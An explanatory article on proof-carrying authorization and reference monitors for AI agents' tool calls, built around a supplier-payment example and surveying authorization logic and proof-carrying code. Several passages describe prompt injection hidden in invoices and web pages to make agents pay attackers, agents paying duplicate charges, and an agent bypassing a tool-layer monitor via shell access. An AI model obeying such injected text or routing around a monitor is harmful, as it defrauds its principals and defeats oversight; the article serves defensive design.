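# Proof-carrying authorization and machine-checkable justifications for AI agents' tool calls

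## AI agents, tool calls and the idea of a checkable permission

Proof-carrying authorization is a method of access control, the part of computer security that governs who may do what with a protected resource. Whoever requests an action attaches a justification that a program can check, and the action runs only if the check succeeds. Computer scientists developed the idea in the late 1990s for code from untrusted sources and for requests across networks. In 2025 and 2026, several groups began to adapt it, or similar ideas, to AI agents.

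An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can take actions as well as answer questions. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to run an outside operation. Each call names a tool and gives the arguments for it. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) lists fund transfers, database queries, shell commands and delegating work to other agents among the operations that agents now run through tool calls. The model only produces text. To transfer funds, other software has to read that text and then contact the bank, and a check can run between those two steps.

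One small payment will serve as the example throughout. Alice, a finance manager, lets an agent pay approved suppliers up to 1,000 euros per invoice until the end of the month. Before the month is out an invoice arrives from Acme, which is on the approved list, and the agent produces this tool call:

`pay(supplier = Acme, amount = 900 EUR, invoice = 4417)`

A principal is a person, organisation, program or cryptographic key that can make statements and hold authority. Alice, her employer, the agent, Acme and the bank are all principals. Keys are included because a remote computer may have no information about Alice except the key she signs with. Writers on AI agents often use the word more narrowly to mean the person or organisation an agent acts for, and in that sense Alice is the agent's principal.

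### Why instructions are not enough

The simplest way to impose Alice's limits is to write them into the agent's instructions. But Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) argue in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that text cannot make an agent comply. The agent may make a mistake, something it reads may redirect it, or it may serve interests other than its principal's. They argue that training makes compliance more likely but does not guarantee it.

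It is easy to make even current models mishandle money. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, gave 12 model configurations 80 payment tasks each, with simulated sellers and small but real transfers of a digital dollar. The three best (Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2) passed 79 of the 80 without a payment or budget error. Others did much worse when a seller asked for the same payment twice. Across all the models, agents paid again in 52 of 108 such encounters. Claude Opus 5.5 declined all nine repeat charges, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, paid all nine. Because each model ran each task only once and the purchases were for a fraction of a cent, the results can't be used to predict how often an agent would pay a supplier's invoice twice. They do show that reliability varies sharply between models, which is a problem for Alice if a vendor can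 swap the model behind her agent.

Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that steers it away from its principal's instructions. A line in Acme's invoice might tell the agent to send the money to a different account. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the weakness to how language models work. A model receives its instructions and the invoice as one run of text and predicts what comes next. A database engine, by contrast, distinguishes commands from data, so programmers can ensure it never runs a customer's input as a command. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind databases have.

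Attackers have already targeted payments. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes a campaign that the email-security company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. Financial controllers, who are in Alice's line of work, received fake invoices for around 88,000 dollars, with forged reply chains and a discount about to expire. The emails also contained instructions, hidden from human readers, for any AI agent that might process the inbox.

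*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, also left it out of its final reply. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could read the conversation and knew which action to aim for, so the organisers treat these rates as an upper bound for one-shot attacks of this kind. But an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would give about a 63% chance of at least one success.

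Those models are now old, and newer ones resist attacks better. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company behind the competition. Attacks still succeed, though. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that covers several model families, an AI judge counted 19.6% of attack runs as compromised on average, and a simpler automatic test counted 15.4%. GPT-5 often carried out the injected instructions alongside the requested work, and it finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. Alice could therefore miss an attack, because her invoices would still be processed as usual.

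An agent's provider may have interests that conflict with the client's, even when there is no mistake or attacker. For example, Alice's employer might hire its invoice agent from a firm that earns a commission from Acme. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a hired shopping agent that favours its provider's own products, while the client cannot inspect how it chooses. Better resistance to prompt injection does not help in these cases, because the agent behaves as its builder intended.

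Alice could approve every payment herself, but she would then have to do most of the work she hoped to avoid. The usual advice is to put a check outside the model. In *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, Amazon Web Services tells developers that prompt instructions alone are insufficient and that a deterministic check should run before the tool executes, however the agent arrived at the call. It reserves human review for riskier operations such as financial transactions. David C also recommends safeguards that contain no language model and limit what the system can do.

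### The reference monitor

Security engineers call the component that performs this check a reference monitor. Every protected call must pass through the monitor before it runs. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) credits the concept to work by Anderson in 1972 and adapts it to agents. When the agent issues a tool call *t*, the monitor holds it and computes the state *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*) that would result if the call ran. Here *s* is the current state, a record of whatever matters to the rules. The monitor then applies the rules to *s′*. If they permit that state, the call runs and *s′* becomes the current state. Otherwise, the monitor blocks the call, keeps *s* and sends the agent an explanation.

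For Alice's agent, the state could be a ledger of payments per invoice. The ledger shows no payments for invoice 4417, so a call to pay 900 euros stays under the 1,000-euro limit and the monitor allows it. If the agent then repeats the call, as many agents did in the payment benchmark, the total would reach 1,800 euros, so the monitor blocks it. A monitor that checked only the amount in each call against the limit would allow both payments.

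*Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a monitor called ARM that sits between the model and its tools. The paper applies to ARM the three properties that a reference monitor traditionally needs. The agent must be unable to tamper with the monitor, which ARM achieves by running as a separate process. People must be able to analyse and test it. It must also provide complete mediation, which means that every protected action has to pass through the monitor before it takes effect.

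A system can claim complete mediation and still leave the agent a way around the monitor. Suppose Alice's agent can also run shell commands and read a file that contains the bank password. It could then run a short script that pays anyone without issuing a `pay` call. *Kairos* (2026) makes this criticism of monitors at the tool layer, which receive only the actions an agent declares. Its own monitor works at a lower level, at the input and output of an isolated environment that has no other channel.

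The drawback of the lower position is that the monitor sees network traffic and file operations, and someone has to work out which of them amount to "pay Acme 900 euros". *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that the place of enforcement determines which operations a monitor can observe and which effects it can stop.

### Policies, credentials and signatures

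A monitor applies a policy, which is a set of rules written in a language that a program can evaluate. Alice's policy would permit a payment if the supplier is on the approved list, the total for the invoice stays within 1,000 euros and the month has not ended. Other policies depend on how a request came about. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that blocks an email to an outside address if the email depends on both an untrusted document and confidential data. This combination suggests an injected instruction to leak secrets. The paper treats the agent as a black box that may attempt anything, so the monitor does not need to recognise the attack.

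A monitor also needs to check that the permission came from Alice. She can issue a credential, which is a digitally signed statement by a principal. To sign statements, Alice uses a pair of keys: a private key that she keeps secret and a public key that she publishes. Her computer calculates a signature from the private key and the exact text of her statement, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches the text. If someone changes "1,000 euros" to "10,000 euros", the confirmation fails. A valid signature shows only that the holder of Alice's private key signed that text. The monitor may need another credential, from her employer, to establish whether Alice had any authority over the company's money.

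Uchibeke describes a credential of this type for agents, called an "agent passport". The sample passport allows charges of up to $5,000 each and $25,000 a day, and software checks its signature at every tool call. Uchibeke's company, which develops the passport, tested it by offering the public a bounty of $5,000 for manipulating an agent. When the policy was permissive, attackers managed to trick the model in 74.6% of their attempts. When it was restrictive, a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts. The company was testing its own product, and the two conditions used different policies, so the gap does not measure the effect of the mechanism alone. The 74.6% success rate is arguably the more instructive result, because an external check cannot stop a payment that its policy permits.

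### Finding a proof and checking one

Someone still has to reason from credentials and rules, such as "Alice signed this" and "Acme is on the list", to the conclusion "the agent may make this payment". A proof writes out that reasoning as a derivation in a fixed logic, so that a program can check every step. In ordinary words, the proof for the Acme payment would go roughly as follows. Alice signed a statement that lets the agent pay approved suppliers up to 1,000 euros per invoice until the end of the month. Acme is an approved supplier. The ledger shows no earlier payment on invoice 4417, 900 is less than 1,000, and the month has not ended. Therefore the agent may pay Acme 900 euros for that invoice.

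A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof that someone else supplies, which can take much less work than finding one. For example, someone who tests whether 8,633 is prime by trying the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) will fail 23 times before discovering that 89 divides it. Someone who is given the answer "89 × 97" needs only one multiplication to confirm that 8,633 is not prime, and doesn't need to trust the source of the answer.

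A checker can safely ignore where a proof came from only if it is sound, meaning that any statement whose proof it accepts follows from the stated assumptions. In the puzzle, a sound checker must confirm that the two numbers multiply to 8,633 and that both are greater than 1. Without the second test, it would accept "1 × 7" as proof that 7 is not prime. Developers have had to fix soundness bugs even in the checkers of Lean and Rocq, two of the best-known systems for computer-checked mathematics.

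Soundness guarantees nothing about rejected proofs. If a checker rejects "83 × 104" as a factorization of 8,633 because the product is 8,632, 8,633 may still have factors. Similarly, Alice's policy may permit the payment even if the checker rejects the agent's proof, because the agent may have argued badly for something it was entitled to do.

The proof for the Acme payment is easy to find, and a policy engine, which works out for itself whether a call is allowed, could reach the same answer directly. Proofs are more useful when permission is harder to establish. The agent's authority might depend on a long chain of credentials from several departments, and someone must find the right ones among thousands. Or the limit might apply to a whole project. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a total budget with no separate cap on each payment. The agent chooses the amounts and their order, and proves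 each time that the payment, with any possible fees, keeps spending within the total. The search for a proof may be long, but the agent does it, and nobody has to trust the agent because the trusted side checks the proof.

### Three questions about one payment

Suppose the agent now sends a certificate with its request to pay Acme. A certificate is any machine-checkable object that accompanies a request, such as Alice's signed credential or a proof.

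The credential by itself shows that Alice's key signed a general permission, which does not mention Acme or invoice 4417. The certificate could add a proof that this particular payment follows from the permission, given the approved list, the ledger and the date. The proof would still assume that the list and the ledger are correct.

The checker might run at Alice's company, at the bank or at the firm that supplied the agent. A bank has little reason to rely on a check that the agent's supplier ran. Wherever the checker runs, the keys, the clock and the software that connects an accepted call to the actual transfer also have to work.

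Compliance does not show that the company should make the payment. Acme may never have delivered the goods, or a fraudster's firm may be on the approved list. The person who turned Alice's wishes into rules may have capped each call at 1,000 euros when she meant each invoice, in which case a second payment of 900 euros for the same invoice would also comply. Palumbo and colleagues assume that the policy faithfully represents what the user intends, and their guarantee does not cover unsafe actions that the policy permits.

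## Writing permissions as logic: who says what, and who acts for whom

The argument for the Acme payment combines statements from several principals. The company sets a policy, Alice delegates part of her authority, the purchasing department keeps the supplier list, and the agent requests a payment. Authorization logic records who made each statement and whose word is enough on which subject. Ordinary logic deals only with what is true, so it has no notation to distinguish the purchasing department's statement that Acme is an approved supplier from the same statement made by Acme.

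Researchers at Digital Equipment Corporation and their collaborators worked out the basic operators in the early 1990s. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes a system built around principals and a "speaks for" relation between them. *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) sets out a logic for it.

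### Says, speaks for and controls

The formula `A says s` means that the principal A makes or supports the statement s. The statement can be a fact, such as "Acme is an approved supplier", or a request, such as "pay Acme 900 euros". Principals include keys, so a message s with a valid signature under the key K becomes `K says s`.

`A speaks for B` means that whatever A says, B says too, so A has B's authority. If the agent speaks for Alice, its statements count as hers. A key speaks for its owner, and a member of a group can speak for the group.

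`A controls s` is an abbreviation for `(A says s) → s`, where the arrow means "implies". It means that A is trusted on this one statement. In the 1993 calculus, an access control list is a list of such formulas. Without such a formula, A's statement proves only that A made it. For example, if Acme signs "Acme is an approved supplier", the monitor will not conclude from this that Acme is approved unless Acme controls that statement.

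| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | from `s` and `s → t`, infer `t` | If s is true and s implies t, then t is true. |
| Closure | `A says (s → t) → (A says s → A says t)` | A principal also says whatever follows from its own statements. |
| Necessitation | if `s` is a theorem, so is `A says s` | Every principal says every truth of logic. |
| Speaks for | `(A speaks for B) → (A says s → B says s)` | A's statements count as B's. |
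| Controls | from `A controls s` and `A says s`, infer `s` | If A has authority over s, A's word settles it. |

The closure and necessitation rules make `says` broader than ordinary speech, because a principal says every consequence of its statements, including those it has never derived.

The monitor also uses these rules to trace a signature to a person. It receives a delegation signed with Alice's key, so it starts with `AliceKey says s`. The company has certified that `AliceKey speaks for Alice`, and the monitor trusts the company about who owns which key. It can then conclude `Alice says s` by the speaks-for rule. Abadi and colleagues work through the same steps for a certification authority, an organisation that vouches for keys.

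### The Acme payment as a derivation

Let `pay(x, n, i)` stand for "the company should pay n euros to supplier x for invoice i", where x, n and i are variables. (The 1993 calculus has no such variables, but later logics do.) "Within limits" is short for Alice's three conditions: x is an approved supplier, the total paid on invoice i, including this payment, is at most 1,000 euros, and the month has not ended.

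Once the monitor has checked the signatures, it has the statements in lines 1 to 5. It adds some assumptions of its own and derives the rest.

| Line | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `Company says (Alice controls pay(x, n, i))` | company policy |
| 2 | `Company says (Purchasing controls approved(x))` | company policy |
| 3 | `Alice says (Agent speaks for Alice on pay(x, n, i) within limits)` | Alice's delegation |
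| 4 | `Purchasing says approved(Acme)` | supplier list |
| 5 | `Agent says pay(Acme, 900, 4417)` | the request |
| 6 | `Company controls` the statements inside lines 1 and 2 | monitor's assumption |
| 7 | `Alice controls` the statement inside line 3 | monitor's assumption |
| 8 | `paid(4417) = 0` and `today ≤ month_end` | ledger and clock |
| 9 | `Alice controls pay(x, n, i)` | 1 and 6 |
| 10 | `Purchasing controls approved(x)` | 2 and 6 |
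| 11 | `approved(Acme)` | 4 and 10 |
| 12 | `Agent speaks for Alice on pay(x, n, i) within limits` | 3 and 7 |
| 13 | `Alice says pay(Acme, 900, 4417)` | 5, 8, 11 and 12 |
| 14 | `pay(Acme, 900, 4417)` | 9 and 13 |

The agent's request counts as Alice's at line 13 because lines 8 and 11 show that it is within her limits. Company policy gives Alice control of payments, so her request authorizes the payment.

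Suppose the agent doesn't attach the supplier list. Line 4 is then missing, so line 11 can't be derived. The purchasing department still controls approvals, but the monitor has no statement from the department. The agent still speaks for Alice on payments to approved suppliers, but nothing establishes that Acme is one. The derivation therefore stops before line 13, and the monitor refuses the payment because only the agent, not Alice, has requested it.

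If the agent sends the list a minute later, the derivation succeeds as before. In this kind of policy, an extra credential can add conclusions but never remove any, so a lost credential can only cause a refusal. This no longer holds if a policy uses negation, as in "pay any supplier that is not on the blocked list". Garg and Pfenning, in *Non-Interference in Constructive Authorization Logic* (2006), advise against such rules. To verify that a supplier is not blocked, the monitor might have to search every record on every machine, and it could grant access because it missed one.

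### How much Alice hands over

Alice could have signed a simpler credential, `Agent speaks for Alice`. That credential would authorize the Acme payment, but also a payment of 50,000 euros to an unknown firm, since company policy lets Alice make one. The agent could also approve expenses or do anything else that Alice controls. If the agent signed `Broker speaks for Alice`, that would count as Alice's own statement, and a monitor that lets Alice delegate freely would accept Broker as her representative.

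Abadi (2006), in *Access Control in a Core Calculus of Dependency*, defines the unrestricted relation as a claim about all statements X, and limits it by adding a condition C:

```
A speaks for B:                for all X, (A says X) → (B says X)
A speaks for B, limited by C:  for all X, (C(X) and A says X) → (B says X)
```

Alice's limits on action, amount and time go into C. The agent can't appoint Broker under this delegation, because `Broker speaks for Alice` is not a payment.

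The limits on amount and time depend on facts that no credential contains. *Stateful Authorization Logic* uses the word "stateful" for conditions that affect what a policy permits, although the policy does not determine when they change. Alice's ledger and the clock are both examples. The 1993 calculus leaves out time, so it does not explain how a principal can tell a new message from a replay. Suppose the agent signs a request to pay Acme 400 euros, and someone later submits a copy of it. The total on the invoice would be 800 euros, still under the limit, so the derivation succeeds a second time. To prevent this, the monitor needs another condition, such as accepting each serial number only once.

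Alice's company may also want to treat her agent differently from Alice. The derivation above drops the agent at line 13, so the last step would be the same if Alice had made the request. Abadi and colleagues define a compound principal, `B for A`, that keeps both names. The company could then require a second signature for requests from `Agent for Alice` but not for requests from Alice. Their example is a file server that refuses to send a user's files to a workstation known to be malicious, even though the user has logged on there. The calculus also has roles. `Alice as Payer` has only the powers that policies grant to Alice in that role, so she can delegate from the role without giving the agent her other powers.

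### Plausible axioms with bad consequences

Line 7 assumed that Alice can delegate her own authority. The hand-off axiom extends this assumption to every principal: `A says (B speaks for A) → (B speaks for A)`. Abadi and colleagues prefer to assume hand-off only where it is reasonable, because A may be a group. If every clerk in the purchasing department speaks for the department, the axiom would let any clerk give an outsider the department's authority by signing `Outsider speaks for Purchasing`.

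Another candidate is the axiom Unit, `s → (A says s)`, which means that every principal says everything that is true. It helps when one principal's rule refers to another's statement. Suppose Alice had signed "if the agent says to pay, then pay". The closure rule produces a payment order from Alice only if *Alice says* that the agent asked, but the monitor has only the agent's own request. Unit lets the monitor derive the first from the second. Abadi points out in the lecture slides *Logic in Access Control* that the weaker axiom `(B says s) → (A says (B says s))` would be enough.

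Unit has an unwelcome consequence in classical logic, which assumes that every statement is either true or false. Suppose Alice says s. If s is false, then "not s" is true, and by Unit Alice says that as well. She has now contradicted herself, and since everything follows from a contradiction, she says everything. In symbols:

`(A says s) → (s or (A says false))`

One wrong remark by Alice about an invoice would then count as an order to pay anyone any amount.

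The slides give a second consequence, equivalent to this one in classical logic. If s implies t, then anyone who controls s also controls t. For example, if the company gives the agent control over "pay Acme and record the payment", the agent also controls "pay Acme", because the first implies the second. It could then pay without recording anything. This conflicts with the principle of least privilege, under which a principal should have only the powers its task requires.

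Constructive logic avoids both results. It accepts "s or not s" only when there is a proof of one or the other, so the argument about Alice's remark fails. Abadi derives Unit and hand-off as theorems of a constructive calculus that has neither consequence. Some risk remains. If the monitor can prove that s is false, Unit still commits Alice to a contradiction, which is one more reason to keep negation out of policies. The purchasing clerk could still admit the outsider, unless the company limits what clerks may say on the department's behalf.

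Supporters of constructive logic add that its proofs preserve evidence. A classical proof can show that a request is permissible whether or not some statement holds, without recording which case applied. Hirsch and Clarkson (2013) report this argument in *Belief Semantics of Authorization Logic*, although they believe a classical version of their constructive logic would be easy to build. The case for constructive logic is strongest for systems that include Unit.

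### Which principals can affect a decision

An administrator may want to know whose statements could affect whether a payment is authorized. Garg and Pfenning prove a relevant theorem, which they call non-interference. If neither the policy nor the request mentions a principal K, and the policy has no rule that ranges over all principals, then the request has a proof with K's statements exactly when it has one without them. Even if K's statements contradict each other, they do not affect any other principal's statements.

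A stranger's signed order to pay himself 50,000 euros therefore has no effect. The proviso matters for Alice's company because the company's rules apply to every supplier x, and Acme is both a supplier and a principal. To use the theorem, the company would have to treat suppliers' names as a separate type of object. The theorem also does not cover the agent, which the policy mentions and whose statements are supposed to count.

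### What a program can decide

A policy language is more convenient if a program can always determine whether a request follows from the policy. DeTreville (2002) designed Binder, a security language that resembles the simple database language Datalog with `says` added. In Binder, the purchasing department's control over approvals is a one-line rule:

`approved(x) :- Purchasing says approved(x).`

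The symbol `:-` means "if". Datalog cannot build new objects from old ones, so a finite set of credentials leads to a finite number of possible conclusions. A program can keep adding conclusions until no new ones appear, and then answer yes or no. Abadi states that a Binder query takes polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. He also notes that the same word can mean different things to different principals. For example, Purchasing's `approved` might cover only office furniture, and no rule of the logic would show that.

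Alice's policy needs slightly more than pure Datalog, which cannot add 900 euros to the ledger total. SecPAL, a language by Becker, Fournet and Gordon, extends the Datalog approach with constraints on values such as numbers and dates. It restricts how rules may use those constraints so that queries stay decidable.

General delegation is harder to express. *SAFE* (Thummala and Chase, 2015) describes a system whose core is similar to Binder, in which a rule can trust a particular speaker on a particular predicate. The core cannot express general `speaksFor` because Datalog lacks nested expressions, so the system handles it in a separate scripting language. This limitation matters little for Alice, who wants to delegate only one kind of statement.

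Abadi's definition of "speaks for" ranges over all statements, which makes it higher-order. His calculus builds on System F, where no program can decide for every formula whether a proof exists. A program can still check a proof that someone else has found, and Abadi suggests that the requester could supply one. Other logics fall between these extremes. In *Logics in Access Control*, Genovese, Giordano and colleagues define a constructive logic that has `says` and "speaks for" but no quantifiers. They show that a program can decide whether a formula has a proof, and that the memory it needs grows polynomially with the formula's length. With known methods, the running time can still grow exponentially.

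A decidable language is probably enough for an agent with a spending limit and a supplier list. Higher-order logic becomes attractive when a company cannot foresee what its departments will need to delegate, or when the policy requires mathematical reasoning.

### An error in Nexus Authorization Logic

Designers of a logic can get its rules wrong. Schneider, Walsh and Sirer published Nexus Authorization Logic (NAL) in 2011 for distributed systems, where one machine may know nothing about another's state. Hirsch and Clarkson (2012), in *Nexus Authorization Logic (NAL)*, explain with an example why such a logic should not contain Unit. Two machines each run a process, and a register on the first machine currently holds zero. By Unit, the process on the second machine says that the register holds zero, although that process may have no access to the register.

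NAL has no Unit axiom, but Hirsch and Clarkson found that its rules let anyone derive Unit in two steps. From an assumption s, a rule intended for theorems gives `A says s`, and dropping the assumption then gives `s → (A says s)`. In their revised version, each step records its assumptions, and a conclusion that depends on s can be attributed to A only if `A says s` as well.

Their 2013 paper contains the first machine-checked proof that an authorization logic's rules are sound. It gives each principal a "worldview", the set of statements it believes, and defines `A says s` to mean that s is in A's worldview. The proof, about 2,400 lines of Coq (now Rocq), shows that everything the rules can derive is valid under this definition.

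The checked proof covers a fragment of NAL called FOCAL, which leaves out restricted delegation. The fuller 2012 logic includes it, but its Coq proof was still unfinished and lacked the cases for delegation. Neither proof therefore covers line 13 of the derivation above, where the agent's request becomes Alice's because it falls within her limits.

Soundness also depends on what `says` means. A cut-down version of Abadi's calculus is unsound under Hirsch and Clarkson's definition, yet other researchers proved it sound under a different one. Abadi interprets `A says s` to mean that the monitor could derive s by combining what it already accepts with what A has contributed. Unit is harmless on that reading because the monitor can always derive what it already accepts.

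### Who asked, and why

Suppose that another supplier, Brill, sends an email with a hidden instruction for the agent to pay 950 euros on invoice 5120, for goods that nobody ordered. The agent follows the instruction and signs `pay(Brill, 950, 5120)`. Brill is on the approved list, the amount is under the limit and the month has not ended, so the derivation succeeds and line 13 becomes `Alice says pay(Brill, 950, 5120)`.

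The formula is correct in the logic's sense, even though Alice would deny having said any such thing. Abadi notes that `A says s` can hold when A never uttered s, because somebody said it on A's behalf or A caused it to be said. Here, Alice delegated to the agent, and the agent made the request. The formula records who asked, but the derivation doesn't include the reason for asking, in this case an injected instruction.

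If Brill had signed the order itself, the monitor would have refused it, because nobody gave Brill control over payments. By sending an email, Brill gets the agent to make the statement instead.

Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computing time. The company's compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could collect usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing data.

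Hardy observes that the code for writing debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when somebody gave the compiler the licence. Similarly, an agent that summarises suppliers' emails can do little damage with the company's money until Alice signs the payment delegation. According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from both its user and its licence, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given file.

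The 1993 calculus can express this. `Compiler quoting User says s` means that the compiler says that the user says s, and the billing file's access list would not include that combination. In the same way, a payment request from `Agent quoting Brill` could be refused. The difficulty is getting the agent to use the label. The compiler ran fixed code, and its programmers knew at each point whose authority it should use. An agent that has mistaken Brill's instruction for part of its job will make the request in its own name.

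Software outside the model would therefore have to attach the label, by tracking which inputs influenced each call. The monitor that Palumbo and colleagues describe does such tracking when it blocks emails that depend on untrusted documents. Authorization logic alone typically gives no guarantee about where information flows, as Abadi acknowledges in his slides. Arden's *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* combines authorization and information flow control in a single programming language.

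Hardy's own remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorizes its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no capability for the billing file could not direct output there. For Alice's agent, the purchasing department could issue a separate capability for each order. Brill's email could not create a capability for goods nobody ordered, so the agent could not pay for them. A different email could still persuade the agent to use a genuine capability too early, for example to pay Acme before the goods arrive.

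## Proof-carrying code and proof-carrying authorization

Researchers attached proofs to programs before they attached them to requests for permission. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed proof-carrying code so that an operating system could safely run other people's code inside its kernel, the core of the system, where one bad instruction can corrupt the whole machine. System designers usually checked such code while it ran, which slowed it down. With proof-carrying code, the supplier provides a proof that the code is safe, and the kernel checks the proof once, before the code runs.

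### Proof-carrying code

The kernel's designers publish a safety policy that states what untrusted code may do, such as which memory it may read, and which conditions will hold when it starts. A program called a verification-condition generator reads the code one instruction at a time and produces a formula that is true only if every instruction obeys the policy. The supplier proves this formula by any available method and attaches the proof to the code. When the package arrives, the kernel's generator produces the formula again from the code itself, and a proof checker confirms that the attached proof proves it.

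Take a simplified policy for code that inspects network packets. The code may read any byte inside the packet and nothing outside it, and it may assume that every packet is at least 64 bytes long. If byte numbers start at 0, three fragments of code lead to these formulas:

| Code | Formula to prove |
|---|---|
| Read byte 12 | `length ≥ 64 → 12 < length` |
| Read byte 200 | `length ≥ 64 → 200 < length` |
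| If the packet is longer than 200 bytes, read byte 200 | `length ≥ 64 → (length > 200 → 200 < length)` |

The formula for byte 12 is easy to prove, but the formula for reading byte 200 without a test has no proof because it is false for a 64-byte packet. Adding the test makes the formula provable but slows the code slightly each time it runs. Necula and Lee suggest adding such tests when suppliers can't prove their code safe as it stands.

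An attacker cannot get unsafe code accepted by altering the package. Changing the code usually changes the formula that must be proved, so the old proof fails the check. If the proof still passes, the altered code is also safe.

Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, short programs that an application gives the kernel to pick out the network traffic it wants. They wrote four filters of 8 to 47 machine instructions. Their theorem prover, which they admit was a toy, took about 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof, not counting times when a programmer had to supply a fact about arithmetic. Checking a proof took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds on a 175 MHz workstation, so it was thousands of times faster than finding one.

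Once its proof had been checked, a filter ran at full speed. Necula and Lee ran the filters on 200,000 packets from a busy university network and compared them with equivalent filters that used older methods. The proof-carrying filters were about ten times faster than the BSD Packet Filter, an interpreter that tests memory accesses as they happen, and about 25% faster than filters with tests inserted into their machine code. One filter had to process 1,200 packets before the time it saved over the interpreter matched the time spent checking its proof, and 28,000 packets before the same was true against the inserted tests. At the network's rate of about 1,000 packets a second, this took roughly one second and half a minute, respectively.

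The filters were easy to certify because they contained no loops. To handle a loop, the generator needs an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass, and finding one often takes human insight. Necula and Lee also certified a 39-instruction routine with a loop. The routine ran twice as fast as the kernel's own C version, but they had to write the invariant by hand, which they considered the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically. Proofs can also grow exponentially with the length of the program, although code and proof together never exceeded 1,610 bytes in these experiments.

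The same two researchers later applied the method to mobile agents, which are programs that move to another organisation's computer and run there. These agents contained no language model. The host's policy could limit which data a visiting program read and how much computing time it used, as well as which memory it accessed.

The weak point of the original design was the verification-condition generator, a complicated program in the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. A later version of the generator had to follow loops and indirect jumps using annotations from the supplier. If the generator overlooked some type of memory write, its formula would omit those writes, and a valid proof of the formula would certify an unsafe program.

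Andrew Appel and colleagues at Princeton removed the generator from the trusted base with foundational proof-carrying code. They defined in logic what each machine instruction does to the processor's registers and memory, and what it means for a program to be safe. The supplier has to prove safety directly from those definitions, and may use a shortcut such as a type system only after proving it sound. The host then needs to trust only the logic, the checker, the definition of safety and the description of the processor. The proofs are harder to construct, but the supplier does that work.

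### Safe programs and permitted requests

Suppose Alice's company buys a payment script from an outside contractor. With proof-carrying code, the contractor could prove that the script never pays more than 1,000 euros in total on one invoice, whatever invoices it receives. The company could check that proof once and run the script for years. It wouldn't need to know who wrote the script, because the proof is about the script's instructions. Necula and Lee contrast this with a digital signature, which someone can put on an unsafe program as easily as on a safe one.

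In proof-carrying authorization, the proof establishes that one particular request follows from the policy and the credentials. The contractor's proof, by contrast, would not show that anyone had authorized a payment. Signatures are necessary for proof-carrying authorization because the outcome depends on what Alice and the purchasing department have actually said. The conclusion can go out of date if a credential expires or the ledger changes.

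An authorization proof also does not predict what the requester will do next. Alice's agent could send a valid proof for the Acme payment and then ask to pay a stranger. This limitation makes the method usable with a language model, because a proof that one payment is permissible can ignore how the model works. Proving something about everything the model might output is far beyond the techniques that worked for packet filters.

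### A logic too general to decide

Appel and Felten (1999), in *Proof-carrying authentication*, applied the idea to access control. Several systems for handling credentials across organisations already existed, each with its own built-in rules. Bauer (2003), in *Access Control for the Web via Proof-Carrying Authorization*, gives the example of rules for passing on a delegated privilege. In SPKI/SDSI, a credential has a yes-or-no mark that determines whether the recipient may delegate the privilege further. In PolicyMaker, the policy must explicitly approve any further delegation. Either rule may suit a given company, but software written for one system can't interpret credentials written for the other.

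Appel and Felten started from higher-order logic, in which formulas can make claims about all formulas. The operators of a particular scheme then become definitions within the logic. Bauer's dissertation and the web system that it describes define `says` roughly as follows:

`A says F` means: there is a statement G such that `A(G)` and `G → F`

Here `A(G)` means that principal A supports G directly, for example with a signature. From this definition anyone can prove that if A says F, and F implies H, then A says H. The proof uses the same G, which implies F and therefore H. A requester can send such definitions and lemmas along with a proof, so the checker needs only the rules of higher-order logic and a few additions for matters such as signatures and time. It does not need built-in rules for each organisation's notion of delegation.

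This generality makes the logic undecidable, like Abadi's calculus, so Appel and Felten require users to submit a proof with each request. The requester's software can work within a small, decidable part of the logic that covers its own kind of credentials, and the server will accept the result as an ordinary higher-order proof.

A second argument for this division of labour applies even when the logic is decidable. Garg (2007), in *An Introduction to Proof-Carrying Authorization*, considers a file that someone may read as the system's administrator, as the file's owner or with the owner's permission. A reference monitor might have to try all three possibilities, while the person requesting access usually knows which one applies. With longer policies, the monitor's search can become impractical, but checking a proof takes time proportional to its length.

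Garg's premise is not always true, because an employee may know that her department has access to a system without knowing which credentials establish that access or where they are. The first full implementation for web pages had to deal with this problem.

### One request on the web

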